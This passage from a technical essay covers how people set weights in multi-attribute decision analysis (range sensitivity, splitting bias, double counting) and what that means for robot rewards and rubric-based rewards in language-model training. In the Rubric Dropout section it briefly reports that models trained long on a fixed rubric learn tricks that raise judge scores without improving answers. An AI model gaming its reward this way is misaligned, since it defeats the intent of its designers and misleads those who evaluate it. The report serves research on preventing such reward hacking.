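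Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a second experiment with a doubled range and only two features, gas mileage and the weight of the car. They told 69 students that "the experimenter" considered mileage twice as important as weight for three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. In the scenario, someone then found a way to double every car's mileage, but the experimenter still scored the cars 0, 50 and 100, so the correct ratio of the importance weights became 4 to 1. Of the 34 students who were asked only whether the weights should change, 24 said no and 5 gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told the rest that the weights should change and asked in which direction. Seven got the direction right and 14 got it wrong.

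The students' wrong answers may be more reasonable than they seem. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student thinking about fuel bills would therefore have been right to lower the weight on mileage. The experimenter's scores implied that value rises evenly with miles per gallon, but the students had to work that out themselves.

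Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people judge importance with some plausible range in mind, and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes. They suggested that analysts either ask people to compare swings instead of judging importance, or keep asking about importance but define each feature's range to cover plausible options rather than the available ones. Researchers are still divided roughly between these two approaches.

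Later experiments put numbers on the shortfall. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested direct ratio judgements and a regression procedure, which derives the weights statistically. Adjustments were too small with both, though less so with regression. Monat, who collected the published results, lists their RSIs as running from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler reported nearly the same in 2005, with RSIs from 0.07 to 0.73 and again a mean of 0.34. (Beattie and Baron, and Mellers and Cooke, also studied ranges, but inferring weights from judgements of whole options raises problems of its own.)

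Much of this variation depends on which question people are asked. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, and Monat gives the RSIs as 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that the more a task makes people compare values across features, the more their weights respond to ranges. Someone can say how important safety is without comparing it with anything. A swing question requires them to compare two improvements, and a trade-off question requires them to find two improvements of equal value.

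Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, tested this explanation on the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which collects a ratio of importance for every pair of features. Lin used a bottom-up version, in which people evaluate the options before they weight the features, to see if this made the weights more sensitive to range. AHP and direct ratio weights were still significantly less sensitive than swing and trade-off weights. Apparently, seeing the levels first is not enough if the weighting question lets people ignore them.

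Swing weighting does not guarantee that weights will change with the range either. Monat cites a 1984 study in which Stewart and Ely used swing weights to assess the results of pollution control and found large violations of the range principle. Trade-offs have the highest RSIs, but Fischer also found that they give extra weight to the most important feature, which the anchoring that Sun and colleagues describe would explain. This bias could inflate the RSI of trade-offs, because if a wider range makes a feature the most important one, the extra weight it gets will look like sensitivity to the range.

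### What partial adjustment does to the robot

The RSI converts easily into the robot's exchange rate. Assume the operator goes on weighting time at twice energy. The number of minutes that the robot will spend to avoid one close pass then rises in a straight line with the odds on close passes, from 1 minute with no adjustment to 10 with full adjustment:

minutes per close pass = 1 + 9 × RSI

| How the operator sets the weights again | RSI | Minutes per close pass |
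|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old range weights | 0 | 1.0 |
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 6.6 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 6.7 to 8.0 |
| Adjusts fully | 1 | 10.0 |

The careful trip from the first district beats the quick one only if a close pass is worth more than 7.75 minutes. That requires an RSI above 0.75, and only the upper end of the trade-off figures is that high. The middle rows are rough guides at best, because they use Fischer's RSIs for a tenfold change in a different kind of problem, and RSIs vary widely even within one study. But they suggest that asking the operator again with a good question recovers more than half of the lost value of a close pass, while asking about importance recovers very little.

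### Monat's three cars

Monat constructed an example to show how a partial adjustment can produce a bad decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the buyer's list cost almost the same.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance, 0 to 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
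| Style, 0 to 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total, local scales, price weight 0.7 | 3.00 | 4.08 | **7.00** |
| Total, local scales, price weight 0.507 | 4.94 | 3.47 | **5.07** |
| Total, local scales, price weight 0.179 | **8.21** | 2.44 | 1.79 |
| Total, global scales, price weight 0.7 | **5.52** | 4.98 | 4.92 |

On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0, although their prices differ by only $200. With uncorrected weights, the Cavalier wins easily. Monat assumes that the buyer's weight of 0.7 on price referred to a range of $8,000. The corrected weight is then 0.179, and the Accord wins. If the buyer makes only part of the adjustment, with an RSI of 0.62 for price, the weight is 0.507 and the Cavalier still narrowly wins.

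Monat doubts that any reasonable person would choose the Cavalier. The buyer's own weights support this. If $8,000 is worth 0.7 of the total, then $200 is worth 0.0175, while the Accord's advantages in the other three features are worth 0.08, so this buyer should be willing to pay about $900 extra for the Accord.

The example is finely balanced, though. The Accord is best on everything except price, where it is worst, and the Cavalier is the reverse. The Cavalier therefore wins whenever price has more than half the weight, which happens at any RSI below 0.63. Swing weighting had an RSI of 0.62 in Fischer's experiments, so it just fails this test, while trade-offs at worst produce a tie. Monat deliberately chose a feature with a heavy weight and nearly equal levels, and acknowledges that a low RSI often does not affect the decision.

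### Global scales or swing weights

Monat's remedy is to stop asking people for the adjustment and to score the options on global scales. If the buyer calls $12,000 an excellent price and $20,000 a terrible one, the three cars score between 4.875 and 5.125 on price. The buyer can go on saying that price matters most, and the $200 difference still has almost no effect. (The last row of the table applies this to all four features with the original weights. Monat's published totals of 6.07, 4.15 and 3.90 also favour the Accord, but Monat changed the weights slightly and left performance and style on their local scales.)

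The method fits how people talk about importance. Monat argues that when every bridge design far exceeds the safety standard, safety is still as vital as ever to the person choosing, and only the small differences in safety have become unimportant. Global scales let an analyst keep this distinction instead of saying that safety itself has become unimportant. They also resemble the scales people already use. When Monat had 42 people rate the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88 percent said they had compared the restaurants with others they knew.

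Monat then compared the two methods on three similar cars, with 42 graduate students and staff. With global scales and importance weights, the Accord came first and the Saturn came above the Cavalier for everyone. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord still came first for 41 of the 42, but the Cavalier came above the Saturn for 6. People whose two rankings disagreed had given a $200 price swing a median weight of 0.33, while the others had given it 0.11. The first group had evidently weighted price in general, although they were asked about a $200 swing. The result was similar for televisions, where 23 percent of people ranked the two weaker sets the "wrong" way round under swing weighting and nobody did under global scales. The methods hardly differed for electric guitars.

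These experiments show that swing weighting can fail in the way Monat describes, but they are much weaker evidence that global scales with importance weights are accurate. In each experiment, the supposedly best product was better on everything except price or another financial measure, where it was worse by a few dollars or by $100. On a global scale that difference is almost zero, so nearly any importance weights will give the expected ranking. Monat would need a case in which the ranking depends on getting the weights right. The six people also may not have made a mistake, since the Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn, and the Saturn's only advantages were one mile per gallon and one point for style.

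More seriously, an importance weight still needs a range. In the car experiment, people's idea of a terrible price varied from $22,000 to $60,000. Someone who keeps the weight on price at 0.7 but widens the price range from a span of $8,000 to a span of $50,000 cuts the value of a dollar by a factor of about six. Monat's method works only if people have the same end points in mind when they state importance as when they name the extremes. Monat suspects that they do, subconsciously, but says that this needs testing. The existing evidence is discouraging, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat objects that these intuitive ranges were really local, because von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for global extremes.

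The robot's operator could make the same mistake. Suppose the operator pictures a range of 0 to 4 close passes when giving them a weight of 0.571, but the designer applies that weight to a global scale of 0 to 40. A close pass is then worth one minute, just as if the designer had used a local scale and forgotten to adjust.

Fischer preferred swing weights and trade-offs because their RSIs are closer to 1, and defended local scales by arguing that outcomes a person needs to tell apart may look identical on a global scale. Weber and Borcherding reviewed the same evidence in 1993 and advised analysts against any method that relies on judgements of importance. Monat mentions another advantage of local scales, which is that assuming constant trade-offs between features is safer over a narrow range.

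The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an analyst can ask swing questions on a global scale. Bana e Costa and colleagues did this in 2008, with a "good" and a "neutral" level of each feature as the reference points. The combination corrects for the range only once, because a wider scale lowers the score of a given improvement and raises the weight of the full swing, and the two changes cancel. Monat doubts the combination because it seems to correct twice. For the robot, the designer would fix a scale of 0 to 40 close passes and then ask what the whole swing is worth, preferably with a trade-off question as well. The scale also has to stay fixed. Monat mentions a colleague whose idea of an excellent and a terrible price for a gallon of gasoline went from 15 and 40 cents in 1973 to $1.25 and $4.00 by the time of the study. If an operator's idea of a "terrible" trip gets worse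 with experience, the weight of each close pass will change unnoticed unless the designer writes down the end points.

### Unequal gains in rubric rewards

Rubric rewards can have the same problem even when nobody changes the rubric, because many judge models give continuous scores. If a judge answered only "met" or "not met", and was always right, each criterion would contribute exactly its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score is the log-probability of answering "yes" minus the log-probability of answering "no". If such a judge's answers are confident on spelling but uncertain on tone, its scores will vary widely for spelling and little for tone.

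Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain, Δₖ, as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that do not. If the rubric's author gives it a weight of wₖ, its effective weight is

wₖ × Δₖ

When Mistral-7B, a small language model, was the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain was one standard deviation above the average therefore counted about two and a half times as much as one whose gain was the same distance below, even though both had the same stated weight.

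Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, the obvious remedy, made the total reward worse at ranking answers when Fan and colleagues tried it. Their dataset included the correct verdicts, so they could calculate the gains accurately. They measured how often the total reward put a whole group of answers in the right order, with answers that met more criteria ranking higher. This accuracy fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent, and on a second dataset it fell from 14.87 to 12.39 percent.

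It fell because the division also magnifies noise. Suppose spelling has a gain of 20 and tone a gain of 5, and the judge makes a chance error of 5 points on tone. That error equals a quarter of the reward for correct spelling before the division and all of it afterwards.

Decision analysts normally treat the price of a car or the length of a trip as known, so a small range means that the options really are similar, and the correct weight depends only on what the difference is worth. A small gain in a judge's scores, however, may mean only that the judge is unsure. In that case, meeting the criterion is still worth as much, but the score is weaker evidence that an answer meets it, which is a good statistical reason to give the score less weight. A designer who corrects a gain has to consider both effects.

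Unequal gains do cause errors. When they favoured the better of two answers, the original scores ranked the pair correctly 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent when they favoured the worse one. To reduce these errors, Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. For each group of answers to the same prompt, they sort all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, then clip the scores to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised accuracy from 75.30 to 77.22 percent with Mistral-7B on the first dataset, and from 36.99 to 42.12 percent with a stronger judge on the second. A model they trained on the clipped scores also did better on a writing benchmark, scoring 52.2 compared with 45.8 for training on the original scores.

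They also tried the importance weights that came with the first dataset. Compared with equal weights, these lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is little evidence of whether the weights were good, because the "correct" order counted every criterion equally.

### Normalization that moves during training

Developers who train a language model on several rewards face the problem again in the training algorithm. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

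Designers usually add several rewards together, and GRPO then divides the total by one number for the whole group. This division cannot change the order of the answers, but the raw units of the rewards strongly affect the total. *Decomposer* (2026), about a model that turns written music into computer programs, warns that rewards with high variance can dominate the total even when the designer intended several rewards to count.

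*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed dividing by the standard deviation earlier than GRPO does. GDPO subtracts the group average from each reward, divides by that reward's own standard deviation, and only then applies the weights and adds. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the trade-offs between rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid losing information that GRPO discards. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better answer earns one reward or both, while GDPO assigns different ones.

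GDPO's developers trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and 0 or 1 for correct format. Average accuracy rose from 30.2 percent with GRPO to 32.8 percent with GDPO, and the share of answers in the right format rose from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Other developers have adopted GDPO, including for search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for molecule design in *C-MORAL* (2026).

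In a decision analyst's terms, though, GDPO puts every reward on a local scale and keeps the weights fixed. The scale depends on the other answers in the group, so it differs between questions and shifts as the model improves. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics question, of which eight are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The standard deviations are 0.516 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so dividing by them makes being correct worth 1.94 and being short enough worth 4.

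Suppose the designer gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.75. One answer is correct but too long, and another is short but wrong. The plain weighted sum gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0.75. Under GDPO, correctness is worth 1.94 and length is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the wrong answer gets the higher advantage. As with Monat's $200 price difference, a reward on which the answers barely differ now matters most.

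Whether this is a fault depends on where the weights came from. If the units are arbitrary, as they may be when one reward runs from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, GDPO discards nothing of value. But if someone has worked out that a correct answer is worth more than a short one, GDPO can override that judgement whenever long answers become rare. Punishing a rare failure heavily during training may have some benefit, and GDPO's results suggest that the distortion does not usually do much harm, but a designer cannot rely on the weights to fix how much of one reward is worth giving up for another.

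Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights had little effect unless the change was large. They trained a larger model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On a set of hard competition problems, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to length being the easier reward, which the model maximizes first whatever the weights. GDPO's moving scale could add to the effect, because in the example above length is worth 2 even at a weight of 0.5, slightly more than correctness. But the scale cannot be the main cause, since the weights had just as little effect under GRPO.

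Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped. With GDPO, accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as a designer would expect. The reward is no longer a plain weighted sum, because the value of a short answer now depends on whether it is correct.

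A designer who wants rewards in comparable units and stable trade-offs between them could instead divide each reward by a constant chosen before training, which would be a global scale. Liu and colleagues compared GDPO only with GRPO, with and without the division by the standard deviation, so their results do not show how much of GDPO's advantage depends on letting the scale change during training.

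## Weights that grow when a feature is split

A feature's range also shrinks when the designer splits it into parts. The delivery robot's energy cost, which runs from 20 to 60 cents a trip, might combine the cost of electricity with the cost of battery wear. If each of these varies by 20 cents, each swing is worth half as much as the swing on the total, so an operator who gave energy cost 25 points in swing weighting should give each part 12.5. But people tend to adjust too little when ranges change, so the two parts will probably get more than 25 points between them.

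Suppose the operator gives each of the two parts of energy 20 points, and still gives 100 to close passes and 50 to time. Energy's share of the total rises from 25/175, or 0.143, to 40/190, or 0.211, and the minutes equivalent to one cent rise from 0.25 to 0.40. Now suppose a faster route saves 10 minutes but costs 30 cents more. The robot should take it, because 30 cents are worth only 7.5 minutes to the operator. The new weights treat 30 cents as equal to 12 minutes, so the robot takes the slower route.

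Decision analysts call this splitting bias. A reward designer can cause it by accident, because the number of features often depends on which quantities the robot happens to log.

### Value trees

Analysts usually arrange features in a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and measurable attributes at the bottom. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) shows one for traffic plans in the Helsinki area. It has three objectives (personal service, environment and socio-economic influences) and ten attributes, such as travelling comfort and urban scenery.

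There are two ways to weight a tree. In hierarchical weighting, the person divides the weight level by level, first among the objectives and then among each objective's attributes. In Pöyhönen's example, two objectives get 0.70 and 0.30. The attributes under the first get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 of its weight, so their final weights are 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14. In non-hierarchical weighting, the person weights all the lowest attributes at once, and an objective's weight is the sum of the weights below it.

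Someone who answered perfectly would get the same weights both ways. Level-by-level weighting is easier when there are many attributes, because the person compares only a few at a time. It also seems to protect against splitting bias. If the operator first gives energy cost a weight of 0.143 and only then divides that weight between electricity and wear, the two parts still add up to 0.143. The protection is incomplete because a person who can see that one branch has many attributes may give the whole branch more weight. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, mention analysts who hid the lower levels until people had weighted the main objectives.

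### Evidence and explanations

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees that divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree under several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

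Weber and colleagues explain the bias by attention, since an attribute that appears on the list is easier to think of and seems more prominent. For example, an operator may forget about battery wear when the list includes "energy cost" but has no separate entry for the battery. If this explanation is right, some of the extra weight could be a correction, because the shorter list made the person overlook something they care about. The analyst can check by asking whether the person had counted the battery as part of "energy cost".

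A second explanation is that people start by spreading points evenly over whatever is on the list. This would account for the smaller effect when people judge whole options, since they don't assign points in that task. But the effect did not disappear there, so habits in using points are probably only part of the cause. A third possible explanation, which Marttunen and colleagues credit Weber's team with pointing out, is that people are insensitive to range. These explanations overlap, since someone who starts from equal points and adjusts too little will also seem insensitive to the smaller ranges of the parts.

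### Averages and individuals

Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on splitting bias, all of which reported that the weights changed after a split. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Averaged weights tend to be nearly even, regardless of how individuals assign them.

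For example, suppose three operators all use the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, but each feature is ranked first by one operator, second by another and third by the other. Each feature's average weight is one third, even though no operator weighted the features equally. Now suppose one feature is split in two, and a larger group gives similarly steep weights to the four features, using every possible order equally often. Each feature then averages one quarter, so the split feature's total rises from one third to one half. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that people spread their points evenly.

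The objection is right about the cause, but the bias still exists. If the same people weight both trees, and nobody changes the total they give to the split feature, the average total cannot change. A rise in the average therefore shows that some people's totals rose, but not how many people were affected, by how much, or why.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also show that weights based only on a ranking are easily biased when the tree changes. If energy ranks last of the robot's three features, the rank-order centroid formula gives it a weight of 0.111. If energy is split into electricity and wear, and these rank third and fourth, the formula gives the four features weights of 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. Energy's total weight almost doubles to 0.208, although the operator's rankings are consistent.

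A later experiment by Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that individuals' weights did change with the structure of the tree. Pöyhönen attributes this to the way people use numbers, which also makes weighting methods disagree. The numbers people give often reflect little more than a ranking, but the analyst treats them as exact ratios and scales them to sum to one. In effect, people apply a rough centroid formula of their own.

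### Training and correction

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried to prevent the bias with instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. University students and local residents weighted several versions of the value tree. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave grew in proportion to the number of sub-attributes.

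The students' success is less encouraging than it looks because, according to Marttunen and colleagues, some of them treated the experiment as a calculation exercise aimed at minimizing the bias. They may have learned to make the totals match without thinking harder about the lake. The residents were more like the people whose preferences a designer would want. In a separate experiment, however, Pöyhönen found that greater awareness of the method can reduce the biases, so training may still be worth the time if an analyst works through the answers with each person.

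If the robot's operator behaved like the residents, each new part of energy cost would get the full 25 points:

| How the designer lists energy cost (invented figures) | Total points | Range weight | Minutes per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 25 points | 25 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Two parts, 20 points each | 40 | 0.211 | 0.40 |
| Two parts, 25 points each | 50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Three parts, 25 points each | 75 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
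| Four parts, 25 points each | 100 | 0.400 | 1.00 |

A close pass is worth 10 minutes in every row, because the points for close passes and time stay the same. But the split still affects the people the robot meets. With energy in three parts, the careful trip's extra 13 minutes and 10 cents count as 20.5 minutes, while the two close passes it avoids count as only 20, so the robot chooses the quick trip.

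Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, tried to correct the weights afterwards. They assumed that a person starts with equal weights in each partition of the tree and then adjusts them too little towards their real preferences. The simplest formula with this behaviour is

stated weight = (1 − p) × true weight + p/n

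where n is the number of features weighted together and p is the strength of the pull towards equal weights. One set of answers cannot reveal p, since nearly equal weights may be what the person really wants. Jacobi and Hobbs therefore asked each person for two sets, one hierarchical and one non-hierarchical. The people were employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans to expand the system.

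Two sets of weights let the designer estimate p. In the robot example, suppose p is 0.2. When the operator weights the three main features, energy gets 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2/3, or 0.181. When the operator weights all four lowest-level features, electricity and wear each get 0.8 × 0.071 + 0.2/4, or 0.107, for a total of 0.214. The true weight is the same in both calculations, so the gap of 0.033 comes entirely from the pull. The gap equals p × (2/4 − 1/3), so p is 0.2, and the designer can then recover the true weight of 0.143.

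Jacobi and Hobbs found evidence of such a bias. But the correction depends on an assumption about how people adjust. The simple formula works only if the pull is equally strong in both sets of answers, and any difference with another cause, such as a careless answer, will look like bias. A designer who finds a gap can also show it to the operator and ask which total is right, as Keeney and Raiffa would advise.

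### Trees in real applications

Most of this evidence comes from experiments, often with students who had nothing at stake. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same biases in 230 sets of weights from 61 real environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. The trees had between 3 and 51 lowest-level objectives, with an average of about 15.

They could not test splitting bias itself, because that requires people to weight the same problem with and without the split. Almost all the cases also used level-by-level weighting, and only one definitely weighted everything at once. Instead, they compared large and small branches of the same tree in 103 sets of weights from 23 cases. In 71 percent of the sets, the average objective in the smallest branch had more weight than the average objective in the largest. They call this asymmetry bias. It works in the opposite direction to splitting bias,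 because the more finely a branch is divided, the less weight each part gets.

Marttunen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with seven equally important objectives, two in one branch and five in the other. The larger branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If someone weights the branches equally, each objective gets a weight of 0.25 in the small branch and 0.10 in the large one. Something similar may have happened in 32 percent of the sets, where the largest and smallest branches had roughly equal total weights.

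The 71 percent is weak evidence of a bias, however. People who weighted perfectly would produce the same pattern if each branch covered a concern of similar importance and the analyst had divided some concerns more finely, because each part of a divided concern should count for less. Knowing whether a small branch has too much weight requires the true weights, which Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge nobody has. The sets of weights are also not independent, since one case supplied up to 25 of them.

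One comparison is harder to dismiss. In 20 sets, the most important objective was in a branch that did not have the highest weight, so the branch's weight could not explain why the objective ranked first. In 17 of those sets, the objective was in the smallest branch. This shows how strongly the shape of the tree can affect which objective ranks first, even if the people involved would have endorsed the result.

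Environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22, and the trees listed nearly twice as many environmental objectives (5.7 compared with 3.1). Splitting may not explain the difference in weight, because people had usually weighted the main objectives directly, and many participants were stakeholders with environmental concerns who would not have to pay for the project.

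*Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists equal weighting among the biases that are difficult to correct, but in their cases Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it among main objectives, whose lowest and highest weights averaged 0.15 and 0.43. This doesn't refute Jacobi and Hobbs's idea that people start from equal weights, because weights can be quite unequal and still be more equal than they should be.

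For the robot, a careless choice of branches could do as much damage as a careless split. Suppose the tree has one branch for close passes and another for time, electricity and wear, with correct weights of 0.571 and 0.429. An operator who calls the branches equally important makes a close pass worth 7.5 minutes instead of 10, just below the 7.75 minutes at which the robot switches to the quick trip. Here the branch with fewer objectives loses weight, so level-by-level weighting does not always favour such branches. Marttunen and colleagues recommend asking check questions across branches, such as how many minutes a close pass is worth. They also suggest trying to simplify any tree with more than 15 objectives.

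### Double counting

Electricity and battery wear are separate costs, so an operator who cares about both is correct to list them separately, and the only error is that the weights are too large. Double counting is an error in the list itself, as when adding "pedestrians who step aside" penalizes close passes a second time.

The difference affects the remedy. Suppose every close pass makes someone step aside. An operator who considers the two features separately will correctly say that avoiding either event is worth 10 minutes. The reward then penalizes each encounter by the equivalent of 20 minutes, although neither answer was biased. Asking better weighting questions about each feature will not help, so the designer has to remove one feature or make the two share a single weight. Removing electricity or wear, by contrast, would leave out a real cost.

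### Overlapping criteria in rubrics

Rubrics for language models are prone to both errors, because adding a criterion takes only a sentence. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), a consultant with over 15 years of experience reduced a longer rubric to five criteria that were supposed to be mutually exclusive: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. Experts then scored 210 responses from three AI agents.

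Correlations between the criteria still ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. The highest was between data integrity (whether the facts are right) and execution precision (whether the calculations are right). Asthana and colleagues suggest that the rubric measures two or three underlying factors. If correct facts and correct calculations are really one quality, an equally weighted average gives that quality 40 percent of the score.

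But the criteria could be correlated without overlapping in meaning. A capable agent tends to do well on every criterion. A single expert also gave all five scores for each response, so a good impression on one criterion may have raised the scores on the others. Asthana and colleagues caution that the correlations do not mean that any criterion can be dropped.

Some overlaps are plainly double counting. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example with two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which three overlapping criteria each reward, so it wins when the criteria are weighted equally.

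The proposed remedy is a version of the analytic hierarchy process in which a language model compares each pair of criteria in both orders. The model picks only which criterion is more important, and each clear choice counts as a fixed ratio between the two weights. If the choices conflict too much, the model compares the pairs again. This method consistently beat equal weights on six benchmarks at predicting which of two answers people preferred, and training with it also produced better models.

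It is less clear whether pairwise comparison corrects for overlap between criteria. Take a rubric with three criteria that all reward a recommendation and a fourth that rewards explaining the drawbacks. Equal weights give the recommendation 0.75 of the score. Suppose the model rates the fourth criterion as more important than each of the others, and the fixed ratio is 2. The fourth then gets 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, so the recommendation still counts for 0.6. The ratio would have to be 3 for the recommendation and the drawbacks to count equally. The recommendation can therefore get too much total weight even if every comparison is right. The benchmark gains may come mostly from giving less weight to minor criteria such as tone.

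### Weighting by correlation

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, lower the weights of correlated criteria directly. For each prompt, the model being trained writes eight answers, and a judge compares every pair of answers on every criterion. This gives each answer a win rate on each criterion. After rescaling the win rates on each criterion to run from 0 to 1, the method gives criterion k a weight proportional to

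dₖ = σₖ × Σ (1 − ρₖₗ)

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the rescaled win rates on criterion k, ρₖₗ is the correlation between criteria k and l, and the sum covers all other criteria. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the answers well and its results differ from those of the other criteria.

In the example with three copies and one separate criterion, assume that the copies correlate perfectly, the fourth criterion is uncorrelated with them, and all four have the same σ. The sum is 1 for each copy and 3 for the fourth criterion. Dividing by the total of 6 gives the copies a combined weight of 0.5 and the fourth criterion 0.5, which removes the double counting exactly. With two separate criteria instead of one, the copies together get 0.43 when they should get 0.33, so the correction is only partial in larger rubrics.

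Shen and colleagues mix these weights with the rubric's original ones and use a distance formula to turn the results into a reward. A model trained this way averaged 63.02 on four writing and chat benchmarks, compared with 60.24 using only the original weights. A version that accounted for how well each criterion separated the answers, but not for correlation, averaged 61.46. Accounting for correlation may therefore have added about 1.5 points, although the two versions also measure separation differently.

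With only eight answers, the correlations are noisy. The measured correlation between two unrelated criteria has a standard deviation of about 0.38. The weights also share a drawback with GDPO's moving scale. Because they depend on the current group of answers, the value of meeting a criterion changes from one prompt to the next, even if the designer's priorities stay the same.

### Dropping related criteria together

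*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different consequence of overlap. A model that trains for long enough on a fixed rubric learns tricks that raise the judge's scores without improving the answers, such as opening every answer with a neat list. To make such tricks less reliable, the method removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

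Dropout protects less when criteria overlap. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f and r criteria reward the same trick, all r are absent with probability fʳ. With f = 0.5 and three such criteria, the trick goes unrewarded on only one step in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, which raises this to half the steps.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions and had a stronger judge, not used in training, grade the results. For the largest model, random dropout of about half the criteria raised the score from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medicine. Block dropout scored higher than random dropout in both fields at every size. The researchers also measured how much of a dropped criterion's signal survived in the remaining criteria, and found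 that blocks could cut this from 41 to 7 percent. However, those blocks were based on the judge's verdicts, while the blocks used in training were based on the criteria's wording, so the 7 percent figure shows what an ideal grouping could achieve.

Dropout makes overlapping criteria harder to exploit, but it does not correct their weights. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, random dropout only multiplies an answer's average advantage by a constant. Three copies of a criterion therefore still count three times on average. Getting the right trade-off between a recommendation and an explanation also requires correcting the weights.

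### A single underlying quality

A fourth approach gives up the weighted sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric like an exam, in which each question gives some evidence of a student's ability. An answer has an unknown quality z, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, allowing for a prior assumption that extreme qualities are rare. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards if one of them met harder criteria.

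On average over four datasets, models trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than models trained on the weighted sum. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

A common quality, z, explains why separate criteria correlate, but it does not correct for overlap between copies of the same criterion. The model assumes that verdicts are independent once z is known, and copies violate this assumption. An answer that makes a recommendation passes all three copies of the recommendation criterion, and the formula counts this as three independent pieces of evidence that the answer is good.

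The assumption that the criteria all measure one quality is also quite strong. Yazdani and colleagues tested how well verdicts on the other criteria could predict which answers would meet a given criterion. The predictions scored 65.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so an answer's general quality evidently leaves much of each verdict unexplained. Some of the remainder is noise from the judge, but some may be a distinction that the rubric's author wanted to make.

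### Correlated criteria with different meanings

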